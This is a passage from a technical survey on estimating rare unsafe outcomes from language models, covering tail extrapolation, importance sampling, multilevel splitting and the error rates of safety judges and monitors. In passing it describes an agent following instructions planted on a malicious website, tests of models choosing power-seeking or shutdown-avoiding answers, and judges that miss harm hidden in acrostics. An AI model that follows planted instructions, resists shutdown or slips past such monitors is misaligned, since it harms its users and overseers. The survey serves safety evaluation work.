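If k is 2, the chance that an exceedance passes 99 is 0.25%. With 50 exceedances, the relative standard error of k is about 14%, and varying k by two standard errors either way gives a range of 0.05% to 1.4% for that chance. This range is thirtyfold, but it is more useful than one that includes zero. The formula assumes that scores thin out smoothly towards 100, so it doesn't suit a judge who gives many responses exactly 100 or uses only a few distinct scores.

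A bounded scale also hides differences between the most severe outcomes. A judge might give 100 both to an agent that leaks one salary file and to an agent that leaks every customer record. An evaluator can't use those scores to estimate how much rarer the second event is. To estimate that, the evaluator should choose a measure that distinguishes between severe outcomes, such as the number of people affected, before running the test.

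The problem is harder when the worst outcomes have a different cause from the milder ones. Suppose all 50 losses above $1,000 came from careless purchases, for which the extrapolated probability of an $11,000 loss is about 1 in 9 million. Suppose also that once in 100,000 episodes the agent follows instructions planted on a malicious website and empties an account, always losing more than $11,000. The true probability is then about 90 times the estimate. A sample of 20,000 episodes has an 82% chance of containing no such event, and the generalised Pareto formula would still fit the careless purchases well.

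Extrapolation is most reasonable for harms that worsen gradually as the same mistake gets larger, such as wasted computation or overspending, and least reasonable for harms that require the model to do a different kind of thing. The second group probably includes many of the outcomes that worry developers most. For those outcomes, more data on careless purchases would make a wrong estimate look more precise without correcting it.

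### Forecasting the most dangerous query

Extrapolation can also cover queries more dangerous than any in the test set. Jones and colleagues developed a method that does this using each query's elicitation probability p, the share of sampled responses that show the unwanted behaviour. The method forecasts how likely the behaviour is but does not measure how severe it would be.

The method converts each elicitation probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, and a probability of 50% has a score of 0.37. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that for high scores its logarithm follows a straight line,

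ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They estimate a and b by least squares from the ten highest scores in the evaluation set.

The forecast for a deployment of n queries is the score Q(n) that a share 1/n of queries exceeds. Setting S equal to 1/n gives −ln n = aQ(n) + b, and therefore

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.

The paper prints this formula with ln n − b in place of ln n + b, which appears to be a sign error because it doesn't follow from the preceding line. Converting the score back to a probability p(n) gives a power law:

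−ln p(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

For example, if a = −8 and b = −27.9, the highest elicitation probability should be about 1 in 100 million among 100 queries and 1 in a million among 1,000. It should rise to about 1 in 31,000 among 10,000 queries and 1 in 2,300 among 100,000. With the printed sign, the forecast for 1,000 queries would be 99%, so implementations need the corrected formula.

The straight line is the generalised Pareto formula with a shape of 0, applied to ψ. Jones and colleagues thus assume the shape, whereas peaks over threshold would estimate it. Fixing the shape makes the forecasts steadier but may make them wrong. The researchers justify the assumption partly by analogy with the scaling laws of language model training, in which the logarithm of a model's prediction error falls in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. Picking the best of many queries is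 also a form of optimisation, so they expect a similar line. The analogy is a plausible reason to try the method, but trusting it requires evidence from tests.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics, all designed to elicit harmful information. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. In most experiments they measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, or of a keyword within it, because computing either takes only a single pass through the model. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared its forecasts with results for much larger sets of queries.

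The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
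| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in 10,000 to 500,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The method based on the ten highest scores clearly beat the baseline, but its error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average.

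The method also underestimated the highest probability less often than the baseline did, in 34% of forecasts compared with 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make an unsafe model seem safe to release. The baseline probably did worse because it fits a curve to all queries, and that curve mostly describes ordinary ones.

The second row of the table is closest to an evaluator's problem. Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only when the share of queries above the set level was smaller than one over the size of the evaluation set, so a typical evaluation set contained no such queries. Averaging the forecasts from many evaluation sets reduced the error from 0.80 to 0.38. Much of the error in a single forecast therefore came from which queries happened to be in the set, and a developer with only one evaluation set can't reduce this error by averaging.

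The fixed answer is a narrow measure of harm, since a model can give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 or 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere in each one. The method's forecasts of the highest elicitation probability had an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest value in the evaluation set. When that value was below 50% but the larger set contained a query above 50%, the method correctly forecast such a query 75% of the time.

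These results are encouraging, but the test covered at most 10,000 queries and left out topics on which the model failed easily. The highest scores estimated by repeated sampling also tend to be too high. If 1,000 queries all had an elicitation probability of 1% and the evaluator sampled 100 responses to each, the highest observed share of responses showing the behaviour would usually be 5% or 6%. A method that uses only the ten highest scores will select these overestimates, so evaluators should sample those queries again before fitting the line.

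Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. For single questions, their forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The two methods performed about equally well on measures that combined ten questions. The researchers acknowledge that answers to short artificial questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended tasks.

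### Limits of the forecasts

The ten highest scores always span one factor of ten in rarity. In a set of 1,000 queries, they run from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. A forecast for 100,000 queries therefore extends the fitted line over two further factors of ten, and a forecast for a billion queries extends it over six. The tests reached at most three factors of ten beyond the evaluation set. The effect of a small error in the slope grows with every factor of ten, and a new type of dangerous query could bend the line. Jones and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic in expecting the method to work at larger scales on the grounds that this requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot.

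The forecasts have no uncertainty ranges. Jones and colleagues list adding them as future work, along with checking whether the evaluation set reaches the extreme tail. Attackers who change their queries after seeing a model's responses would break the assumption that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The tested models date from 2024, and the slope depends on both the model and the queries, so evaluators of a current model need to refit the slope and test the new forecasts.

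### Forecasts for unseen queries

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* takes a more cautious approach. It estimates the probability of a harmful response to each evaluation query, using a sampling method that makes such responses more frequent, and then forecasts how dangerous a new set of queries will be. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose harm probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries is above τ is

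1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if one query in 1,000 has a harm probability above 10%, a set of 1,000 new queries has a 63% chance of including at least one such query.

The paper takes F directly from the evaluation queries, without fitting a curve to the tail. This avoids assumptions about the tail's shape, but the method can't forecast anything worse than the evaluation set contains. If no evaluation query has a harm probability above 50%, then F(0.5) = 1 and the forecast chance of finding one is zero, even among a billion queries. The formula therefore works best for deployments not much larger than the evaluation set, or for harm probabilities that several evaluation queries exceed.

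The researchers tested the forecasts on 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, 7,725 in total. They put a random 30% in the evaluation set and treated the rest as deployment queries. A plot shows that the forecasts closely matched the results at several levels of τ, but the text gives no error figures.

The random split made the test easier than a real deployment. The chance that all 25 versions of a request ended up on the deployment side is 0.7^25, or about 1 in 7,500, so almost every deployment query was a new wording of a request that also appeared in the evaluation set. Versions of one request can differ greatly in risk, so the test wasn't trivial, but it shows only that the method can forecast risk from new wordings of known requests. Testing it on new requests would require keeping all versions of a request on the same side of the split.

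The paper suggests that its estimates could improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues by replacing the probability of a fixed answer, which is too narrow a measure, with the probability of harm. The forecasts would still depend on the line staying straight far beyond the data.

Evaluators can partly check any of these extrapolations on their own data. With 20,000 scored episodes, they can fit the tail to a random tenth, forecast how many of the remaining 18,000 will pass a high threshold, and compare the forecast with the count. They should keep related tasks together when they divide the data, and repeating the exercise with different tenths shows how much the forecasts vary by chance. A method that fails this test is unsuitable for longer extrapolations. Passing supports extrapolating by about a factor of ten, from 1 in 20,000 to roughly 1 in 200,000, which is far short of one in a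 million.

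## Sampling designed to produce more unsafe events

Instead of extrapolating, evaluators can choose cases so that more of them end in unsafe outcomes. The raw unsafe rate then overestimates the rate in the prompt population, but evaluators can correct it if they know how much more or less often they drew each kind of case than they would have by sampling at random.

### Stratified sampling

The simplest design divides the population into groups (strata), samples each group separately and weights each group's observed rate by its true share of the population. If group g makes up a share W_g of the population and has m_g exceedances in n_g episodes, the estimated unsafe rate is the sum of W_g × m_g / n_g over all groups.

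For a fixed number of episodes, Neyman allocation minimizes the variance by making each group's share of the episodes proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. For a yes/no event with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), or about 0.025 for routine office tasks and 0.19 for hazardous ones. Multiplying by group size gives 0.95 × 0.025 = 0.024 and 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.0096, so about 29% of the episodes should go to hazardous tasks. The table compares designs with 20,000 episodes, assuming the observed rates of 0.063% and 3.8% are the true ones.

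| Share of episodes given to hazardous tasks | Expected exceedances | Variance compared with random sampling | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (random sampling) | 50 | 1 | 14% |
| 19% (allocation based on the original forecasts) | 157 | 0.47 | 9.7% |
| 29% (best allocation) | 226 | 0.45 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 685 | 2.3 | 22% |

The best allocation cuts the variance by 55% at the same total cost, assuming both kinds of task cost the same to run. Random sampling would need about 45,000 episodes to reach the same variance.

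Evaluators don't know the true rates in advance, but rough forecasts are nearly as good for choosing cases. The office forecaster underestimated the hazardous rate by a factor of 3.6, yet an allocation based on its forecasts still cuts the variance by 53%. Using the same two groups to reinterpret a random sample helps far less, removing only 2.7% of the variance even with an unlimited pool of unscored tasks.

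The last row shows that more unsafe events don't always give a better estimate. Routine tasks account for about a quarter of all unsafe outcomes in the population, but with only 2,000 routine episodes, the evaluators would expect to see one unsafe outcome among them. Their estimate would vary widely depending on whether they saw none, one or two.

If forecasts vary continuously, the same rule makes a task's chance of selection roughly proportional to the square root of its forecast risk. A task with 100 times the risk of another is then ten times as likely to be selected. The evaluators also need enough different tasks to choose from. To find 5,700 hazardous tasks, they would have to run the forecaster on about 114,000, which should still take much less computation than running the agent on them.

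### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends this idea to individual cases. Let p(x) be the probability of case x in the population and q(x) its probability under the evaluator's design. Each case receives the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and the estimated unsafe rate is

(1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ)eᵢ,

where eᵢ is 1 for an exceedance and 0 otherwise. A case that the design draws ten times too often counts a tenth as much, so the estimate is right on average. This requires q(x) to be above zero for every case that could be unsafe.

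Let P be the true unsafe rate and w̄ the average weight of the unsafe cases in the population. The variance of the estimate is

P(w̄ − P) / n.

Random sampling gives every case a weight of 1, so importance sampling helps only if unsafe cases have an average weight below 1. The ideal design would draw only unsafe cases, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal P, so a single draw would give P exactly. Building this design requires already knowing P, but good designs come close to it.

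Effective sample size measures how much information unequal weights leave. It is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For a rare event, evaluators should calculate the effective sample size from the exceedances alone. Under the best office allocation, a hazardous task has a weight of 0.05/0.286 = 0.17 and a routine task has a weight of 0.95/0.714 = 1.33. The 226 exceedances have an effective sample size of about 110, which matches the relative error of 9.5%. In the design that gives 90% of episodes to hazardous tasks, the 685 exceedances have an effective sample size of only about 22. Calculated over all 20,000 episodes, the effective sample size of the best allocation is about 15,700, which wrongly makes that allocation look worse than random sampling.

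The variance can become very large when the design almost never samples one kind of unsafe case. Suppose a model responds harmfully to a prompt once in 10,000 times, and half of those responses are in English and half in French. The evaluators sample from a second, deliberately harm-prone model that gives a harmful English response half the time but a harmful French one only once in 10 million times. If harmful responses within each language have equal weights, each English one has a weight of 0.0001 and each French one has a weight of 500. The average weight across the original model's harmful responses is about 250, so the variance is about 250 times that of random sampling.

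The evaluators would probably not notice the error. A sample of 500 responses has a 1 in 20,000 chance of including a harmful French one. Without one, the estimate is about 1 in 20,000, half the true rate, and its apparent standard error is less than 5% of the estimate. The roughly 250 harmful responses in the sample have equal weights, so the effective sample size appears to be as high as possible. If a harmful French response did appear, that one response would raise the estimate to 100%.

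Defensive sampling limits this damage by taking some cases from the original distribution. If 10% of the responses come from the original model, no weight can exceed 10. In the example, the variance falls from 250 times that of random sampling to about five times. But a sample of 500 would still miss the French responses more than 99% of the time.

### Rare failures across prompts

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced the problem of estimating very low probabilities in language models. Wu and Hilton drew random token sequences from eight distributions and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. Their target tokens had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method could call the model only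 65,536 times, so random sampling would usually not have produced the target even once.

Wu and Hilton found that two importance sampling methods, which favoured inputs likely to produce the target token, beat two methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations. This is some support for collecting tail data instead of extrapolating, but the test was narrow. The models had one, two or four layers, and the event was a single token. Because many raw estimates were zero, they adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a safety evaluator wouldn't know.

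Wu and Hilton also describe a case where importance sampling must fail. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, although the probability of that output is easy to work out. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret password would pose a similar difficulty.

Importance sampling works best when failures are concentrated, as Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They changed the names and numbers in several school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. They sample some versions, record which ones the model gets wrong, make the values in those versions more likely to be drawn, and repeat. They also mix in the original distribution to keep the importance weights bounded.

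For one problem and model, the method needed 156 times fewer model responses than random sampling to reach the same precision. For another pair, it needed 4 to 16 times fewer, depending on how many answers the model combined by majority vote. "Five nines" means one failure in 100,000, but the failure rates that Kim and colleagues estimated precisely were mostly between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. They left out combinations of problem and model with too few failures, and a sampling round without any failures gives the method nothing to use in improving the next round. The method can greatly reduce the number of responses needed to measure a known kind of failure, but it can't start from a behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

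### Rare responses to one prompt

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* keeps the prompt fixed and samples responses from a harm-prone version of the original model. It weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the harm-prone one. A more harm-prone model produces more harmful responses but also differs more from the original, which makes the weights more variable. The researchers therefore used a tenth of the queries to choose a version that balanced the number of harmful responses against the variability of the weights.

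The method was tested on 313 harmful queries and five open models, comparing estimates from 1,000 weighted responses per query with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. The estimates mostly agreed, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. In a smaller test on sycophancy and hallucination, the advantage over ordinary sampling was greater for sycophancy, which was rarer.

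The evidence is weaker at the low end of the range. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 ordinary responses contains one harmful response on average, but 37% of such samples contain none. The comparison left out queries whose samples had no harmful responses, so the remaining ordinary estimates at this true probability would average about 1.6 in 10,000. The paper also reports an estimate of 5 in a trillion for one query, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could check.

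Long responses are also a problem, because a response's weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 400 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 2, and 1,000 harmful responses have an effective sample size of only about 18. The researchers mix the two models at every token, which keeps each weight finite, but the upper limit on the weight still multiplies with every token. They suggest extending the method to conversations, where this problem would be worse. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so outside evaluators can't apply it to most commercial models.

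*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a separate harm-prone model. It makes responses with extreme scores more likely by multiplying each response's probability by an exponential function of its score. To sample from this new distribution, the method repeatedly cuts a response at some point, has the model generate a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. It combines samples from several such distributions, from mild to extreme, so that together they cover the whole range of scores. The weights used to combine the samples depend only on the scores and on constants estimated from the samples, because the model's own probabilities cancel out. The demonstration used TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, and the rare events were hard-to-read text and unusually probable or improbable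 text. The design is promising for graded harm scores, but the demonstration is not evidence about safety failures.

### Multilevel splitting

Splitting reaches a rare event through a series of milder ones. For thresholds t₁ < t₂ < t₃,

Pr(Y > t₃) = Pr(Y > t₁) × Pr(Y > t₂, given Y > t₁) × Pr(Y > t₃, given Y > t₂).

If each of the three factors is 0.1, their product is one in 1,000, but the evaluator only has to estimate probabilities of 10%. For the extrapolation in the previous section, the evaluator used the same product but guessed the last factor from the shape of the tail. With splitting, the evaluator measures every factor by generating new cases beyond each threshold.

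Eshra and colleagues' method, RARETRAP, uses splitting to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the most severe responses, which set the first threshold. It then makes small random changes to these prompts to build a new set of 1,000, rejecting any change that brings the response below the threshold. The process repeats until at least a tenth of the responses pass the target.

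For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the intermediate thresholds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens. About 23% of the final set exceeded the target of 6,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233.

The run took 3,700 queries, and the same number of random prompts would produce fewer than one such response on average. If the cases at each level were independent, the relative error would be about 17%. Random sampling would need about 140,000 queries to match that. The real error is larger because many prompts are slightly changed copies of one another. Eshra and colleagues compared four of their estimates, each averaged over five runs, with random sampling, and all four averages fell within the 95% intervals. They don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events.

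These probabilities apply to the method's artificial prompts, not to real use, and changing the prompt distribution changed some estimates more than 50-fold. With the same prompt distribution, the chance of a response of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from about 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only about 30% by the fourth level, so the prompts that led to long responses were quite different from the initial ones.

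Splitting needs a severity score with many levels. A yes/no label has no milder thresholds, and a judge using a five-point scale may give so many ties that no threshold separates the worst tenth. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias their estimates. Splitting also needs a way to change a case slightly while keeping it in the population, which is easy for prompts generated from random numbers but hard for real user requests. It can also miss severe outcomes that have a different cause from milder ones. For example, if an agent empties an account only when it meets planted instructions, small changes to its most careless purchases may never produce that outcome.

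Splitting provides both parts of the threshold-conditional calibration check. The product of the factors gives the frequency of exceedances, and the final set gives a sample of exceedances for computing the excess PIT values. Pion and Vazquez used splitting this way to test forecasts at the best value found so far, where random points would almost never land. They kept a set of 1,000 points below the current best value and moved the set downwards whenever the optimiser found a better value.

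*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied splitting to a model's internal activations instead of its prompts. It used Wu and Hilton's benchmark, on which the importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The new method fits a distribution to activations from ordinary inputs, then moves step by step towards activations that would produce the target token. It was less biased than the best extrapolation method, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which method scored better depended on how heavily the scoring rule penalised underestimates.

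Working with activations avoids the search for unsafe prompts but brings back some of the problems of extrapolation. The sampler explores the fitted distribution, so its estimates are biased if the real activations have a different tail. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to this mismatch. An activation that produces the target may also not correspond to any real prompt, in which case evaluators can't inspect the failure.

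### Weights in the calibration checks

A sample with extra unsafe events also distorts the calibration checks unless evaluators weight it. The weighted occurrence ratio is

Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ(1 − Fᵢ(t)).

For severity, H(u) becomes the total weight of the exceedances with an excess PIT value of u or less, divided by the total weight of all exceedances. Pion and Vazquez use weighted averages of this kind in tcGP. The table applies the formulas to the best office allocation.

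| Quantity | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedances | 226 | 50 |
| Exceedances implied by the forecasts | 67 | 20 |
| Occurrence ratio | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Share of exceedances from hazardous tasks | 96% | 76% |

The unweighted ratio applies to a population in which 29% of tasks are hazardous. The unweighted severity curve would reflect almost only hazardous tasks, which matters if routine exceedances differ from hazardous ones in severity relative to their forecasts. Each exceedance should therefore raise the staircase in PostTail's severity map in proportion to its weight. With an effective sample size of 110, the largest error in the curve would be roughly 0.13, compared with 0.19 for the original 50 exceedances.

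The occurrence map is less sensitive to this sampling. If evaluators chose tasks only by their forecast probability, the share of exceedances among tasks with a given forecast is the same as in the population. An unweighted fit then works as long as the fitted curve can match the true relationship between forecast and exceedance probability. If evaluators also chose tasks by other features, such as the tools an agent could use, they need weights here too.

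Evaluators who design their own sample should record each case's probability of selection, because they can then calculate the weights exactly. Pion and Vazquez had to estimate theirs from how densely the optimiser had sampled each region, which they describe as a heuristic. They mention capping very large weights but didn't do so in their experiments. A cap makes the estimate less variable but biases it, either upward or downward.

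### Why red-teaming successes can't calibrate a probability

Red-teamers search for inputs that make a model fail, and they keep searching where they succeed. Suppose a red team tries 200 prompts of one kind and gets 40 unsafe responses. If prompts of that kind make up one in 1,000 real queries, they cause an unsafe response about once in 5,000 queries. If they make up one in a billion, the rate is about once in 5 billion queries. The red team's results would be the same in both cases, and neither rate includes failures that the team didn't find.

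Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if its users can calculate the sampling ratios. Human red-teamers usually can't, because nobody knows how likely they were to write a particular prompt. An automated search that changes its prompts until one succeeds often has the same problem.

Adding unweighted successes to a calibration sample would distort both corrections. The occurrence map would assign a failure rate of 20% to forecasts that may be accurate for ordinary prompts. The severity map would also be wrong, because red-teamers tend to keep their worst examples. If the severity forecasts were perfect and a red team reported only the worst of every five unsafe outcomes, 67% of the reported outcomes would fall in the worst fifth of the predicted tail, instead of 20%. The correction would then make these forecasts far too pessimistic about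 severity.

Red-teaming results can still help evaluators design the sample. One verified failure shows that the behaviour is possible, and its features can define a new group for stratified sampling. For example, if a red team finds that an agent leaks files when a task includes an unfamiliar web link, evaluators can measure what share of tasks include such links, run a random selection of those tasks, and weight the results by that share.

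## Judge errors and differences between testing and deployment

A corrected forecast can pass every check on held-out test data and still give the wrong probability for deployment. The test and calibration cases share the same judge, prompt population and test environment, so an error in any of these affects both sets equally and the checks can't detect it.

### False alarms among rare events

Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 1 in 100,000. The judge flags 90% of unsafe outcomes (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 safe ones. A million cases contain about 10 unsafe outcomes. The judge flags about nine of them, but it also flags about 1,000 safe outcomes. The measured rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000, roughly a hundred times the true rate, and fewer than 1% of the flagged cases are unsafe.

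*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels sampled content to estimate how often users see policy violations. When the true rate is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means that about half of all flagged items are false alarms. Missed violations distort the estimate much less. If the model catches 90% of violations, the misses lower the estimate by at most a tenth.

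Recalibration fits the judge's mistakes along with the real harm. If the true rate of harm is 1 in 100,000 but the judge flags 1 in 1,000, PostTail's occurrence map would raise an accurate average forecast to 1 in 1,000, because it makes the average forecast equal the flagged rate. The severity map would describe almost only false alarms. Because the same judge scores the test set, the accurate forecasts would fail the checks and the recalibrated ones would pass.

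False alarms distort the estimated rate most where harm is rarest. Suppose the office agent's judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 2,000. Then about 10 of the 50 exceedances are false, and nearly all of those are among the 12 in routine tasks. The true rate in routine tasks would be about 0.015%. The original forecast of 0.05%, which seemed about right, would be more than three times the true rate, and PostTail would raise it further, to 0.063%.

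A judge that scores on a graded scale can overstate how often scores exceed a high threshold, even if its errors average out to zero. If true scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, about 0.13% are above a threshold of 80. Adding random judging errors with a standard deviation of 5 raises that to about 0.37%. Many more cases lie just below the threshold than just above it, so errors move more cases above it than below it.

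### Measured error rates of safety judges

Recent studies have found false-alarm rates far above one in 1,000. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety judges on about 35,000 responses to disguised harmful requests in Chinese. Stronger language models provided the reference labels, and human experts checked a sample. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared one judge with human labels on 855 pairs of responses. In each pair, an agent answered once with its memory of earlier tasks and once without it. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed 6,642 responses that an automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 of them harmful. Most of the 6,642 responses were produced by attacks on the model.

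| Study | Harmful responses flagged | Safe responses flagged | Flagged responses that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Judges the Judges?*, seven judges | 23% to 64% | 3% to 69% | 14% to 65% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, without memory | 95% | 4.5% | 69% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 99% | 17% | 61% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Not measured | Not measured | 22% |

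The false-alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, since risky requests produce more borderline responses. But the share of flagged responses that are harmful, known as precision, would fall as harm became rarer. According to the think tank AEI, OpenAI's monitor for deceptive reasoning in GPT-5 had a precision of 81% and caught 84% of cases. If 2% of the responses in that test were deceptive, the false-alarm rate was about 0.4%. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive and the error rates stayed the same, about 2% of the monitor's flags would be correct.

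Error rates also depend on what the judge reads. In the memory study, the same judge's false-alarm rate nearly quadrupled when the agent used its memory. Memory raised the share of unsafe responses by 20 percentage points when the judge counted them, but by 11 when humans did. All seven judges in the Chinese study missed most harmful answers hidden in acrostics. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance.

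Judges can also understate harm. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, three of four judges missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses. One judge's safety filter blocked it from rating a disproportionate number of violating responses, so leaving out unrated cases would have made the tested model look safer.

Using several judges does not reliably correct judge errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that for some kinds of request, judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

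Some apparent judge errors are disagreements about what counts as harmful. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports an unusually low safety score for hateful content. OpenAI traced this to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations, whereas *Who Judges the Judges?* usually counts a faithful translation of harmful text as unsafe. A judge that was accurate under one policy would have a high error rate under the other.

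### Correcting for known error rates

If evaluators know the judge's error rates, they can work backwards from the flagged rate. Let P be the true unsafe rate, d the judge's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate. The flagged rate Q is

Q = dP + f(1 − P).

Subtracting f from both sides gives Q − f = (d − f)P, and therefore

P = (Q − f) / (d − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language model judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it with d and f estimated from human-labelled cases. For the office agent, the correction lowers the estimated overall unsafe rate from 0.25% to 0.22%.

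When the true unsafe rate is low, the flagged rate Q and the false-alarm rate f are almost equal, so a small error in f causes a large error in the corrected rate. With a true rate of 1 in 100,000, Q is 0.1009% and f is 0.1%. Estimating f as 0.099% would give a corrected rate of about 1 in 47,000, about twice the true value, and estimating it as 0.102% would give a negative rate. Checking the judge on 20,000 safe cases would give a standard error for f of about 0.022 percentage points, which is 22 times the true unsafe rate. Reducing the standard error to the size of the unsafe rate would take 10 million safe cases.

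A poor judge makes the correction unstable however common the unsafe behaviour is. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that the variance of the corrected estimate grows in proportion to 1/J², where J is d − f. When one judge marked answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in Q − f by about 11. Fiedler also shows that applying one set of error rates to two models can make the worse one appear better, with an interval that excludes the true difference. Evaluators should therefore measure d and f on responses from the model they are testing.

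Dobi and colleagues apply the correction only when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For the office agent, that threshold would be 0.025%. By the rule of three, evaluators would need about 12,000 safe cases without a false alarm to show that the false-alarm rate is below it. Pinterest estimates its judge's error rates from a random subsample of the same data, because cases chosen for convenience may be easier or harder to judge.

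### What human review fixes

Reviewing every flagged case is usually better than subtracting an estimated number of false alarms. Reviewers would read about 1,009 cases and confirm nine in the million-case example, and read 50 and confirm about 40 for the office agent. The evaluators should then use the reviewers' scores in both the calibration sample and the test set, so the severity map no longer reflects false alarms.

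Reviewing flagged cases can't find the harms that the judge missed. It estimates dP, the unsafe rate P multiplied by the judge's sensitivity d, so evaluators must divide by d to get P. With 40 confirmed exceedances in 20,000 office episodes, the unsafe rate is 0.22% if the sensitivity is 90%. It would be 0.31% at the highest sensitivity in *Who Judges the Judges?* and 0.87% at the lowest. *A Coin Flip for Safety* doesn't correct for missed harms either, because it labelled only flagged responses and corrected attack success rates only for false alarms.

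Randomly checking unflagged cases is a poor way to find missed harms when they are rare. In the million-case example, one unsafe outcome remains among about 999,000 unflagged cases. Evaluators can instead review more of the cases that scored just below the threshold, and weight the results to account for how often they sampled each score range. They can also give the judge known harmful responses and count how many it flags, but this measures sensitivity only to known kinds of harm.

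A judge that flags nothing provides little reassurance. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes how a judge evaluating customer transaction agents recognised only about a fifth of known defect patterns and reported no defects in one set of conversations. If a judge has a sensitivity of 20% and flags none of n independent cases, the upper bound on the unsafe rate is 15/n, compared with 3/n for a judge that catches every unsafe case. This bound cannot be calculated without human labels to estimate the sensitivity.

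### The same request in different words

Even with a perfect judge, an estimate applies only to the prompts the evaluators sampled, and small differences in wording can change the estimate greatly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the language model Grok-3 generated the 25 paraphrases of each harmful request. These were ordinary rewordings, not attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The table gives the probability of a harmful response to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

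| Model | Original wording | Most dangerous paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

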